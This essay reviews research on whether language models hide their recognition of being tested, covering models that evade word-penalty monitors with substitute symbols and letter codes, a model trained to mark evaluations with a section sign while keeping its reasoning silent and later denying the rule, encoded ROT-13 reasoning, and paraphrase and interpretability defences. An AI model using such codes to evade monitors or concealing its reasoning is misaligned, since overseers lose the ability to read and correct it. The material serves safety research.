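Skaf and colleagues gave models tasks that required them to write out their reasoning. They rewarded correct answers but reduced the reward each time a text search found one of the words that this reasoning normally contains. The prompt never asked the models to hide anything.

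In one task, the small open model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had to multiply numbers such as 234 and 789, which it does by splitting the problem into parts. When the researchers forbade the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they also forbade "times", "by", "x" and a few others, it used a typesetting command for a raised dot. They then forbade about 70 alternatives obtained from ChatGPT, and the model used an unlisted Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk. The post also describes a logic puzzle about imaginary creatures, in which the model avoided a penalty for "tumpus" by writing "tumpsus".

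All these substitutes stay close to the original meaning or spelling. In the coin task, the model replaced "Heads" and "Tails" with less obvious pairs of letters, which differed between runs: R and L, S and D, or P and D. Accuracy dropped when the researchers fixed the first letter, but stayed at 98% when they started the trace with "Flip 1:" and no letter, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop.

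In a third task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about what characters in short stories knew or believed. The researchers penalised the model for using the characters' names. At first it dropped almost all names and its answers got worse. It then began to use nicknames and other stand-ins, though it never stopped using names completely, and its accuracy recovered. It also disguised names that appeared only in the test stories, which it had never been penalised for using, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names rather than a list of replacements.

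A penalty for mentioning tests might spread in a similar way. If a developer penalised the sentence "I am being evaluated", the model might also stop writing that a file looks fake or that an email arrived at a convenient moment. Evaluators would then lose clues that the developer never meant to remove. Skaf and colleagues worry about a broader effect, in which penalising something as trivial as swearing could lead a model to disguise bad intentions in general. They haven't tested this.

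The main objection to these results is that the replaced text may still be easy to read. In a comment on the post, one reader suggested that S and D might stand for "same" and "different", which would be natural abbreviations because each instruction in the coin task told the model whether the coin had landed on the same side as before. The appendix to the post partly supports this, since in one run S appeared to mean "same side as before", R heads and L tails. The reader thought the same model might have noticed the trick if the researchers had used it as the monitor. The reader also argued that this isn't quite steganography, because there is no secret key and a monitor could in principle work out the code.

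The objection is fair. Skaf and colleagues say that their text search is much simpler than the monitors developers would use, and that they chose it partly because it makes evasion easy to identify. Their results show that a penalty can change a model's words while the model keeps using the new ones for the same calculation, but not that a model would find words that a capable reader misunderstands. A judge looking for evaluation awareness would probably still flag "tesst" or "the exam people", although one whose rubric lists exact phrases might not.

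### Why the small model rarely found a code

A stronger monitor would catch the easy substitutes, so only better-hidden ones would avoid the penalty. A model's chance of finding a real code would then depend on exploration, in which the model tries new behaviour that reinforcement learning can reward.

Even the simple code in the coin task was hard to find. Only one of three runs with the final settings produced a model that avoided the penalty without losing accuracy, even though the researchers had already adjusted those settings a good deal. They applied no penalty during the first steps of training, so that the model could learn the task. They then penalised "Heads" and "Tails", and only later the letters H and T.

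They had to delay the last penalty because it counted every "h" and "t" in the trace, including those in ordinary words. If they applied it too early, the model shortened its reasoning to almost nothing and could no longer do the task. They also added a setting to keep the model's wording varied, because earlier runs had become so repetitive that the model hardly tried anything new.

*Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes a surprising way in which training got stuck. The model would write something like "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", and all it had to do for a higher reward was replace one H with another letter. But often it didn't. The formula for the penalty may partly explain this:

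*p* = 1 − e^(−*kn*)

Here *n* is the number of forbidden strings in the trace, some of which count for slightly less than one, and *k* was 0.075. The penalty was about 0.53 for ten forbidden letters and about 0.49 for nine, so replacing one of the ten reduced it by only 0.04. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. Replacing one letter therefore raised the total reward only if it lowered accuracy by less than about four percentage points. A model that hasn't yet learned to read its own new letter could easily lose more accuracy than that.

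Whether the model discovers a code also depends partly on chance. The model made 256 attempts in each batch. If one attempt in 10,000 contained a working code, only about one batch in 40 would include one. The post reports that training went faster when the researchers added ready-made examples of successful codes to the batches. When they told the model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly and reliably, so its main difficulty was discovering a code.

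Discovering a code may be less difficult for larger models. A few quick tests with a 7-billion-parameter model gave about the same results, but companies train their best models with far more attempts. A model that knew it would lose reward for certain words could also try substitutes on purpose, and one with Astra's control over its wording might succeed much more often. Nobody has tested this combination. Testing it would be useful because the difficulty of discovering a code is one of the better reasons to doubt that current models use one.

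### "Watchers" and other odd words

Schoen and co-authors studied OpenAI reasoning traces that contain odd words, including "watchers" and "marinade". "Watchers" is more suggestive of evaluation awareness than "marinade" because it could refer to the people who evaluate the model.

It could also result from drift. Training that rewards only the final answer makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, whether or not it helped. If "watchers" happened to occur in several successful attempts, the model would use it more often. The word would then appear in more successful attempts, and the habit could grow without the word having any purpose.

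The word could also be shorthand. Some developers penalise long traces to save computing time. *Monitoring monitorability* lists this among the reasons to expect that traces will become harder to monitor, because the penalty encourages models to compress them. A model trained this way might use one word for a longer phrase, such as "whoever checks the output". The word would look odd to outsiders but have a fairly stable meaning.

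If "watchers" is a hint at evaluators, it should be more common in tests than in real use. Say it appeared in 20% of traces from tests and 5% of traces from real use. In a collection with equal numbers of both, a trace with the word would have an 80% chance of coming from a test. This would not be enough to show that the word refers to evaluators, because many safety tests involve supervisors, security cameras or auditors, and it might refer to them. Researchers would need pairs of prompts that mention the same people and differ only in how staged they look. They could also check whether the word appears more often when activations show signs of test recognition, and whether removing it changes the model's behaviour, as removing plain statements did in the same study.

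A model trained with a strong length penalty should use more shorthand than a copy trained with a weak one. If a word is shorthand, replacing it with the full phrase should leave the model's answer unchanged, while deleting it should sometimes make the answer worse. If the word comes from drift, deleting it should make no difference, and repeated training runs would probably produce different overused words.

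Most of these comparisons require copies of the model from different stages of training, which only the developer has. More than one of the explanations can also be true, since a word that became common through drift could later acquire a use. If "watchers" meant evaluators, it would be closer to an open hint than to a code, because its ordinary meaning already suggests being observed. "Marinade" would be much stronger evidence of a code if it appeared mainly in tests.

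### Asking a model to reason clearly

One response to odd or missing reasoning is to ask the model to explain itself clearly. This doesn't change the model, and it could lead the model to write down that it recognizes an evaluation when it otherwise wouldn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that asking follow-up questions and reading the resulting reasoning helps further. A request for complete reasoning may help in a similar way if it leads the model to write more.

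However, the request may also make the model more likely to suspect a test. Someone who asks for unusually clear reasoning presumably intends to read it, and Astra sometimes wrote less when it had information about a monitor. Suppose a model recognises 40% of tests and mentions a quarter of those, so its verbalised rate is 10%. If the request raises that rate to 20%, the model may now mention half of the tests it recognises, or it may recognise 80% of tests and still mention a quarter of them.

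To tell these apart, evaluators could add the same request to prompts from real use. If the model also began to call those prompts tests, the request would be part of the cause. Evaluators could also measure recognition separately, for instance with descriptions of activations.

Asking a model to reason in clear language would do little against a well-hidden code. In the shared drive example, the trace with the coded mark reads "Someone may still need that one", which is already clear, so the model could comply with the request and keep the mark. Clear wording rules out only codes that look strange, such as garbled text or words with private meanings.

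### Rewarding readable reasoning

Developers could go further and train the model with a reward for readable traces, which would discourage drift and shorthand. If the model had been using "watchers" to mean "the people evaluating me", it might start writing the full phrase, and a judge would then catch recognition that it had missed before. A reward for readability could therefore raise the verbalised rate even though the model recognises no more tests than before.

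But a grader can only reward what looks clear to it. Schulz and colleagues trained a small model that learned to hide values in innocuous answers, though it was also rewarded for hiding them. A readability reward alone gives a model no reason to hide anything, but if another part of training did, the readability reward would favour codes that look like ordinary prose.

A more likely problem is that the grader also judges whether the reasoning is relevant. In a trace about deleting files, the remark "this whole setup feels artificial" is off topic. A grader that prefers focused reasoning might mark it down, and the model would learn to leave such remarks out. The developer would then have unintentionally penalised mentions of tests. The rubric could tell the grader to ignore off-topic remarks, but the developer would still have to check that the grader does so.

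### Penalising mentions of tests

A direct penalty for mentioning tests is the form of pressure most likely to stop a model from saying that it recognises one. The model would mention tests less often even if it recognised as many as before, and a developer could easily wrongly conclude that it no longer notices them.

Developers might still be tempted to do this, because users may find it annoying when a model treats their real request as a test, and a company may not want its system cards full of reports that its model suspects it is being tested. An honest way to reduce such remarks would be to make test scenarios more realistic or to give the model more accurate information about its situation, which could reduce recognition of tests itself.

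The results so far suggest that a penalty would far more easily lead a model to leave out its suspicion than to encode it. The model can usually do without a code, and the small Qwen model had trouble finding one even when it needed it. The risk of encoding would be greater in a long task where the model has to pass on its suspicion in text, because a model that found an acceptable substitute would earn more reward than one that stayed silent. If the monitor also penalised obvious substitutes, training would favour better-hidden ones, provided the model came across them.

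### OpenAI's rule against grading traces

OpenAI says it does not directly optimise the reasoning of its most capable models, even to make it shorter, more readable or more consistent in style. According to The Decoder, OpenAI explained that such training could stop traces from reflecting the model's actual reasoning. In practice, this means keeping traces away from the automated graders that help set the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model can write "this is a test" without losing reward for it.

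The company has broken this rule by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw traces during part of some models' training, though not GPT-5.5's. The company's analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less useful, and is improving its internal processes to prevent further accidents. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

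This is mildly reassuring about small amounts of accidental grading. It is weaker evidence about evaluation awareness, because a model could mention tests less often while remaining just as open about, say, cheating on a programming task. OpenAI could check this by comparing how often models from before and after the affected training mention tests, alongside a measure of test recognition that doesn't depend on the trace.

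Even when developers don't grade traces, penalties for length can compress the reasoning, and a reward for the final answer can change the trace that leads to it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models' reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's. Until OpenAI understands why Astra has so much more control over its traces, evaluators can't assume that a model will keep writing down its suspicions of being tested just because nobody has trained it to stop.

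## A model trained to mark tests with a symbol

If a model stops writing down that it suspects a test, its activations might still reveal the suspicion. But before evaluators can trust a detector that reads activations, they have to check it on cases where they know whether the model suspected a test. Such cases are hard to find, because asking the model afterwards may itself make it suspect one. The source of a prompt is also a poor guide, since a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test chatbots.

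Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign, which they call the marker, gives them a label for each prompt. It can appear in any answer, whereas an earlier model organism by Hua and co-authors used a quirk of Python code as the signal and so worked only on programming tasks.

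### Teaching the rule and silencing the reasoning

The model learned the rule from 164,470 artificial documents, about 90 million tokens. They describe a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a single section sign to an answer when they classify an interaction as an evaluation. The researchers hoped the model would apply what it learned about X100 models to itself. To strengthen the effect, they could also tell it that it was an X100 model, using the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message.

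After this first phase of training, the model added the symbol, which appeared in 56% of its traces on eight of the datasets that the researchers later used for testing. But the model also discussed at length whether it was in an evaluation and whether to add the symbol. A second phase of training had to remove this discussion without removing the symbol.

For that phase, the researchers collected the model's responses to benchmark questions and to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They kept only the benchmark responses that had the marker and the WildChat responses that lacked it. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then deleted all discussion of evaluations and of the marker, changing as little else as possible. Qwen first learned to imitate 5,000 of the edited responses. Preference training on 31,644 pairs of responses then taught it to favour the edited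 response over the original. In half of the pairs, the researchers also altered the response to avoid, deleting the marker if it answered a benchmark question and adding the marker if it answered a WildChat request.

These examples showed the model exactly what to produce, whereas a penalty for mentioning tests leaves a model to find its own way to avoid the penalty. Each example had a trace that didn't mention the test, followed by an answer marked with the sign. After training, only 0.5% of the model's traces contained the sign.

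However, nearly every second-phase example with a marker was a benchmark question, and every example without one was a conversation with a real user. The model could therefore have learned to mark text formatted like a benchmark, without detecting whether it was being evaluated.

The training also cut the median length of responses on WildChat, counting both trace and answer, from 3,728 tokens to 870. The model may therefore mention tests less often partly because it writes less. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only slightly, from 91.5% to between 88% and 89%.

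### Which tests received the marker

The researchers ran the trained model on 16 datasets, with up to five system prompts. The table shows results for five of the datasets, as percentages. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Agentic Misalignment places the model in a simulated company where it could do harm, for example by blackmailing somebody. The second and third columns give results from a judge that looked for two kinds of statement in up to 200 traces per dataset. The second column is for the original model, and the third is for the trained model, which had been told that it was an X100 model.

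| Dataset | Trace says the prompt looks like a test question | Trace says somebody is evaluating the model | Marker, no system prompt | Marker, told it is an X100 model | Marker, also told it is in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5 → 17.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| BBH | 44.5 → 11.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 83.3 |
| HarmBench | 0.5 → 0.0 | 14.0 → 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
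| Agentic Misalignment | 4.5 → 0.5 | 13.5 → 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| WildChat | 7.5 → 1.5 | 9.5 → 1.0 | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 |

On MMLU, the model marked almost every answer, and the number of traces that mentioned a test question fell by half. On HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, it marked no answers unless the system prompt prepared it to do so. Yet 14% of the original model's HarmBench traces had contained a suspicion that it was being evaluated, so these prompts do contain cues that Qwen can detect.

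The model therefore seems to add the symbol when a prompt looks like an exam, not when it suspects that somebody is checking its behaviour. A comparison across 3,176 prompts supports this. When the original model had said that a prompt looked like a test question, the trained model marked its answer 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% for other prompts. When the original model had said that somebody was evaluating it, the rate was only 10.6%, compared with 23.7% for other prompts. These figures pool all the datasets, so they may mostly reflect differences between exams and other kinds of prompt. They don't show that the model marks the questions it finds suspicious within a single exam.

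When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the marker appeared in 94.3% of HarmBench answers. This shows that the model connects the marker with evaluation, even on prompts it would otherwise leave unmarked, though it didn't have to detect the evaluation itself. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset, including MMLU. A model that only reacted to multiple-choice formatting would have kept marking MMLU answers.

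Telling the model that an enterprise customer was using it had much less effect, and the model still marked 98.3% of MMLU answers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be used by a customer and evaluated at the same time. The model may also give more weight to an exam question than to a general statement about its situation.

The most important exception is Agentic Misalignment, where the model marked only 0.4% of its answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the format, which differs greatly from the training prompts. So the symbol fails on the kind of test in which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have had suspicions without stating them, and its absence there doesn't mean that the model was unaware of the evaluation.

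The markers on 7.7% of the WildChat answers are harder to interpret. The requests come from real users, but the marker should reflect what the model believes, so it is a false alarm only if the model did not think it was being tested. The model may have mistaken some requests for tests. The original model also voiced suspicion on some WildChat prompts, and the collection may contain text that resembles an evaluation, such as attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

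With the X100 prompt, 714 of the 3,457 traces that the judge read came with a marker. At most 97 of those mentioned a test question or an evaluation, so at least 86% mentioned neither. The trained model still mentioned a test question more often in traces with a marker (13%) than in those without (about 1%).

### Three ways to look for recognition

Donnelly and colleagues used these labels to test whether existing tools can detect when the model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it in the trace. They built every tool on the original Qwen model, which had never learned the marker rule, because a tool built on the trained model might have learned only to predict the section sign. They read the activations at 11 points in the prompt, the trace and the answer, always before the marker appeared.

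A linear probe assigns each activation *h* a score *w* · *h*, where *w* is a fixed direction. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from the average for prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The researchers tried four directions found this way. They trained six more probes on sentences from the original model's traces, including some in which the model stated that it recognised a test.

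The Jacobian Lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation inclines the model to produce. It calculates

softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

The matrix *J* describes how a small change to *h* would alter the last layer's activation, averaged over many prompts and positions. The function norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Donnelly and colleagues looked for test recognition by adding up the probabilities of words like "benchmark", "graded" and "fake", and in some versions compared them with those of words like "customer" and "production".

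The title of the Jacobian Lens paper refers to a theory about the small part of mental activity that people can report and reason with. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the method is clearly finding something significant inside models, whether or not the comparison with this theory is apt. Because the method looks for thoughts in the form of words, it may be particularly weak on a model trained to keep quiet about tests. The training could have made the model's recognition of tests harder to put into words without removing it.

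An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues demonstrated this in *Activation Oracles* (2025) on a model that had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle named both the word and the model's goal from the model's activations. Donnelly and colleagues asked their oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and compared the scores it gave to the two possible answers. They did not test natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without receiving a question.

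### How well the tools predicted the marker

To compare the tools, the researchers used AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simple interpretation. If we draw one response with the marker and one without, and *S*₊ and *S*₋ are the scores that the tool gives them, then

AUC = P(*S*₊ > *S*₋) + ½ P(*S*₊ = *S*₋)

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the responses in the wrong order.

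AUC is a fairer measure than accuracy for a tool that nearly always gives the same answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). The oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. But its scores favoured "no" less strongly when the model was sycophantic, and its AUC was 0.83.

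The table shows results for the best version of each tool at the token just before the trace begins, where all three generally worked best. EvalAwareBench consists of harmful requests with signs of a test that the researchers can add or remove, and Triggers consists of harmful tasks with placeholders that hint at a test.

| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
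| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

Even the highest median AUC, 0.717, would be disappointing in practice. If the scores for marked and unmarked responses follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with this AUC would catch only about 20% of marked responses while falsely flagging 5% of unmarked ones.

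The medians also overstate performance, because each comes from the best of many versions of a method. The researchers tried 10 probes, 22 ways to read the Jacobian Lens and 18 ways to question the oracle. They also compared the probes with 12 neutral directions unrelated to testing. The best probe's median of 0.661 was below the 95th percentile for the neutral directions, 0.692, so some irrelevant directions did about as well.

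The wording of the prompts explains the high scores on BBH. Every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A tool can therefore score well by picking up wording that has nothing to do with recognising a test. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

The most encouraging results were on WildChat, where the Jacobian Lens scored 0.821 and the probe 0.794. But a quarter of the way through the trace, the Jacobian Lens dropped to 0.527 and the probe to 0.506. Most readings from a monitor that read activations throughout the reasoning would therefore be almost useless. On Triggers, none of the tools did clearly better than chance at the start of the trace.

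When Donnelly and colleagues added one direction to the model's activations, the marker rate on WildChat rose from 14.8% to 37.5%, and when they subtracted it, the rate fell to 0.9%. But the same direction, used as a probe, predicted the marker on WildChat no better than chance (0.477). Apparently a direction can influence whether the model treats a prompt as a test even if the model's judgements don't normally vary along it. So evaluators who can steer a model away from recognising tests may not be able to detect when it recognises one.

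### Whether the tools or the labels are at fault

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current interpretability methods do not reliably detect unverbalised evaluation awareness. They consider their setting easy, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and gives a visible sign. That makes the methods' failure more worrying, provided the marker really reflects the model's recognition of a test.

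The tools' poor results may be partly due to the labels, since the experiment tests both together. The researchers labeled each prompt from a single response. They justify this by showing that the overall marker rate hardly changed over eight samples of the same prompts. But a stable overall rate doesn't mean that the same prompts get the marker every time. If the marker appears on prompts at random, no tool that reads the activations before the trace begins could predict which prompts will get it.

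The variation between samples gives a rough indication of how much chance determines which prompts the model marks. On EvalAwareBench, the marker rate averaged 11.9% over 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between samples. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of a marker, the expected standard deviation would be √(0.119 × 0.881/200), or about 2.3 points. The observed value is not much lower, so chance may account for much of the difference between marked and unmarked prompts. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 expected from chance alone, so the model probably marks mostly the same prompts each time. Eight samples are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that even a perfect tool would score well below 1 on EvalAwareBench.

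The oracles could also be improved. Donnelly and colleagues trained theirs with the original recipe and generally gave it one activation at a time. Bauer and colleagues found that using a single activation can make an oracle look weaker than it is. When they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation, but 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. They also trained a better oracle, mainly by adding training questions about what a model would go on to think. This raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

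But better oracles still invent details and give vague answers, and Bauer and colleagues describe another problem, text inversion, in which an oracle uses an activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answers the question from that text. An oracle that did this for test recognition would be no better than a monitor who reads the prompt, since it would detect that the prompt looks like an exam and reply "evaluation" whether or not the model had drawn that conclusion.

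Researchers could also check whether the label or the tools are at fault by training a probe directly on the marker, using some of the datasets, and testing it on the others. If the probe predicted the marker well, the activations would contain the information, and the existing tools would be testing for it in the wrong form. If the probe failed too, the label would more likely be at fault. A successful probe might still detect only the plan to write a section sign, which is why Donnelly and colleagues avoided this kind of training for their main comparison.

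### Decoding a trace written in cipher

Interpretability tools did much better in an earlier experiment, described in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025). Fang and Marks fine-tuned an open 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and its answers in normal English. Schulz and colleagues would class this as encoded reasoning.

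The model then answered 50 questions that each took several steps. One asked for the capital of the US state where the first American woman in space was born. The model had to identify the person (Sally Ride), then the state (California) and finally the capital (Sacramento). It got 72% of the questions right. When Fang and Marks deciphered the traces, they found the correct person in 73.5% of them and the correct state in 83.7%.

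To recover the reasoning without knowing the cipher, Fang and Marks used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian Lens that skips the matrix *J* and converts an activation from a middle layer directly into words. While the model was spelling out a word in cipher, its later middle layers often represented the English word. Fang and Marks listed these words in order, dropped repetitions and kept only those the lens gave with high confidence. A small language model turned the fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared the paragraphs with the deciphered trace.

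They report substantial accuracy, and in their examples the method recovered the main steps but not every detail. For the question about Sally Ride, the reconstruction contained the right person, state and capital. It also added a birth year that the trace never mentioned and gave her birthplace as Sacramento instead of "California". In another example, the trace identified Hillary Clinton as the US Secretary of State in 2009. The reconstruction first named Condoleezza Rice, then switched to Clinton with no mention of the contradiction. An evaluator could use such a text to learn what the model was reasoning about, but would have to be careful with individual claims.

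Several features made this task easier than detecting the marker. The cipher replaces each letter with one other letter, so the hidden text was ordinary English. The model had also reasoned in English until a fairly light round of fine-tuning, and Fang and Marks acknowledge that this training may have left its English representations largely intact. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely.

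The trace also repeated the same names and places over hundreds of words, so if the lens missed one mention it could recover the next, and the small model could fill gaps from general knowledge. Recognition of a test is a single yes or no, with nothing around it to correct a wrong reading. The lens also recovered only words that the model was writing at that moment, whereas the silent model wasn't writing about the test at all. An evaluator can therefore expect more help from these tools when looking for a cipher than when looking for an unwritten thought.

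### From a visible sign to a hidden one

Donnelly and colleagues' model had to work out what to signal by judging each prompt, whereas in the messaging experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the prompt supplied the values to hide. The model marked its judgement with a symbol that a reader without the rule wouldn't understand, and usually wrote nothing about the judgement in the trace. So a model can learn to give a one-bit signal that it has recognised a test without first discussing this.

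The model learned to mark tests with the section sign only after the researchers chose the sign, described it in 164,470 documents and corrected the model when it used the sign wrongly. The reinforcement learning experiments by Skaf and colleagues suggest that it is much harder for a model to discover a code by itself. The section sign is also easy to detect. The original model almost never used it, so anyone who counted unusual symbols would notice it in nearly every MMLU answer from the trained model.

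The symbol comes in the answer, after the reasoning is over, so the model can't use it while deciding what to do. A note in the trace could affect later steps, but the symbol has no function for the model, which adds it because it was trained to.

The model answered inconsistently when asked about the symbol. In one exchange, where the system prompt identified it as an X100 model, it explained that it adds the symbol when it recognises a formal assessment. In another, without a system prompt, the researchers asked whether it had been trained to output any special tokens. The model considered in its trace which details might be confidential, then denied adding anything beyond normal language. The researchers can't tell which phase of training taught it to do this. They used only 26 such questions, and the examples show that a model may know a code and still deny it, but not how often this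 model concealed the rule.

An experiment closer to the case of the agent on the shared drive would replace the section sign with a choice between two ordinary phrases and move that choice into the trace. The judge could no longer search for an odd symbol, so the researchers would have to compare many traces to find out whether the wording depended on whether the model recognized a test. They could also swap one phrase for the other partway through a task and see whether the model then acted differently.

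## What paraphrasing a reasoning trace can and cannot reveal

Researchers who don't know which phrase to replace can use a paraphrase test, which rewords the whole reasoning trace. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, have another model rewrite the text so far without changing its meaning, and let the first model continue from the new version. If its later behaviour changes, the original wording may have carried information that the rewriting removed.

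A paraphraser might change "Someone may still need that one" in the shared-drive agent's trace to "It's possible that a colleague has a use for this file". This preserves the reason for keeping the fault report but probably removes any mark that depended on the original phrase.

### Early experiments

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the model finish its reasoning and answer. They did not give the paraphraser the question, which made it less likely to add reasoning of its own. They did not reword whole traces because the model nearly always states its answer at the end, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve that answer.

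On almost all the tasks, accuracy stayed about the same no matter how much of the trace was reworded. But on most of them, written reasoning had added little accuracy for rewording to remove. It raised the score on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but added less than five points on each of the other seven tasks and lowered the score on one of them. The traces were also short, averaging four sentences. So the result is mainly evidence that this model had no code in its traces that helped it with algebra.

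Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a case in which the wording did matter. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The user's biography mentioned only a birth year and whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out which election that was before it could guess the user's politics. When it had to answer immediately, it matched the user's view 54% of the time. When it was trained to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each of which stood for an election year, the rate rose to 80%. Opening sentences chosen at random didn't help, so the gain came from the code rather than the extra text.

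They also measured how much hidden information a paraphraser removes. They hid random messages in answers using several schemes, most of them based on prompts to GPT-4. They then had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answers and tried to read the messages back. After rewording, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, which they convert to at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. The rewording barely affected the quality of maths answers, but it lowered the score for answers to general requests by 8%.

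Roger and Greenblatt conclude that 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. This is plausible for a long calculation, which needs to keep storing new results, but a flag needs only one bit in the whole trace. At that rate, a 4,000-word trace of around 24 kilobytes could hold about 70 bits, which would be enough for the 50-bit plan in the earlier example if the model had already worked the plan out.

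The average also doesn't show how reliably a message gets through. The schemes that did best after rewording hid 30 bits at a time. By the formula Roger and Greenblatt use, an average of 2 bits means that about 8% of these messages arrived complete, if the rest were useless. A model with only one bit to hide could repeat it throughout the trace, so only some of the copies would need to survive. Designers of watermarks, which let software identify text from a language model, usually aim for a single bit that they can read reliably.

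The 3-bit bound depends on the schemes the researchers thought of. They could use outside programs and settle on a code in advance, so their schemes may be better than anything a model would come up with. But they acknowledge that a more advanced model might find codes people haven't imagined.

### What rewording leaves in place

A paraphraser has to be too weak to understand the encoding, or it might preserve the hidden message along with the meaning. This weakness limits what it can change. Roger and Greenblatt point out that if a strong model illustrates an idea with a particular example, a weaker one may not be able to think of another that works as well. In program code, it may not know whether it can safely swap two steps. The shared-drive agent could also leave a mark in the order in which it opens the files, and rewording its trace would not change that order.

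The meaning of the text can carry information too. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by meaning survived ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by wording. Paraphrasing based on knowledge of the encoding strategy removed much of the information carried by meaning, but evaluators who only suspect a code usually won't know the strategy.

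Developers could also reword traces throughout training, but the model might learn a code that survives the rewording. Schulz therefore suggests training a model without a paraphraser and adding one afterwards. If the model performs equally well with the paraphraser, this gives "some confidence" that it isn't using encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser does produce a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and then switch to a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first wouldn't survive the second.

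### Training a model on reworded traces

A model may do worse with a reworded trace simply because the text looks unfamiliar. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes an exploratory run in which Claude had to divide its thoughts into blocks. Even without any paraphrasing, this lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%.

The main experiment avoided this problem by training a model to write in the reworded style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One copy of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its reinforcement learning) then learned to imitate the original traces, and another the reworded ones. If the original wording had contained reasoning that the new wording lacked, the second copy should have done worse. The two copies had very similar accuracy over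 1,500 answers to MATH problems.

The reasoning itself clearly mattered, because smaller base models did poorly when they learned either to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering or to answer with an empty trace. When the experimenters randomly removed 20% of the words from the traces, performance fell sharply, but by about as much for the reworded traces as for the originals. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the originals contained a fragile code.

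In the online discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a reader objected that a paraphraser might replace one code with another. For example, if it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, a model trained on the result could learn to read the bullets instead. The study's author replied that the paraphraser made the formatting more uniform and also varied it at random, which should have broken at least 20% of any connection between wording and later reasoning. On that assumption, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. Both the 20% figure and the 7-point limit based on it are guesses. The author also wrote that a difference of 5 points in some future model would be very concerning, because hidden reasoning could then account for up to 25 points,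 about half the benefit of reasoning.

For maths, this is fairly good evidence against encoded reasoning in that version of Claude. It is much weaker evidence about evaluation awareness, because the experiment measured how well the traces taught another model to solve problems, and a mark that meant "this is a test" would not affect that.

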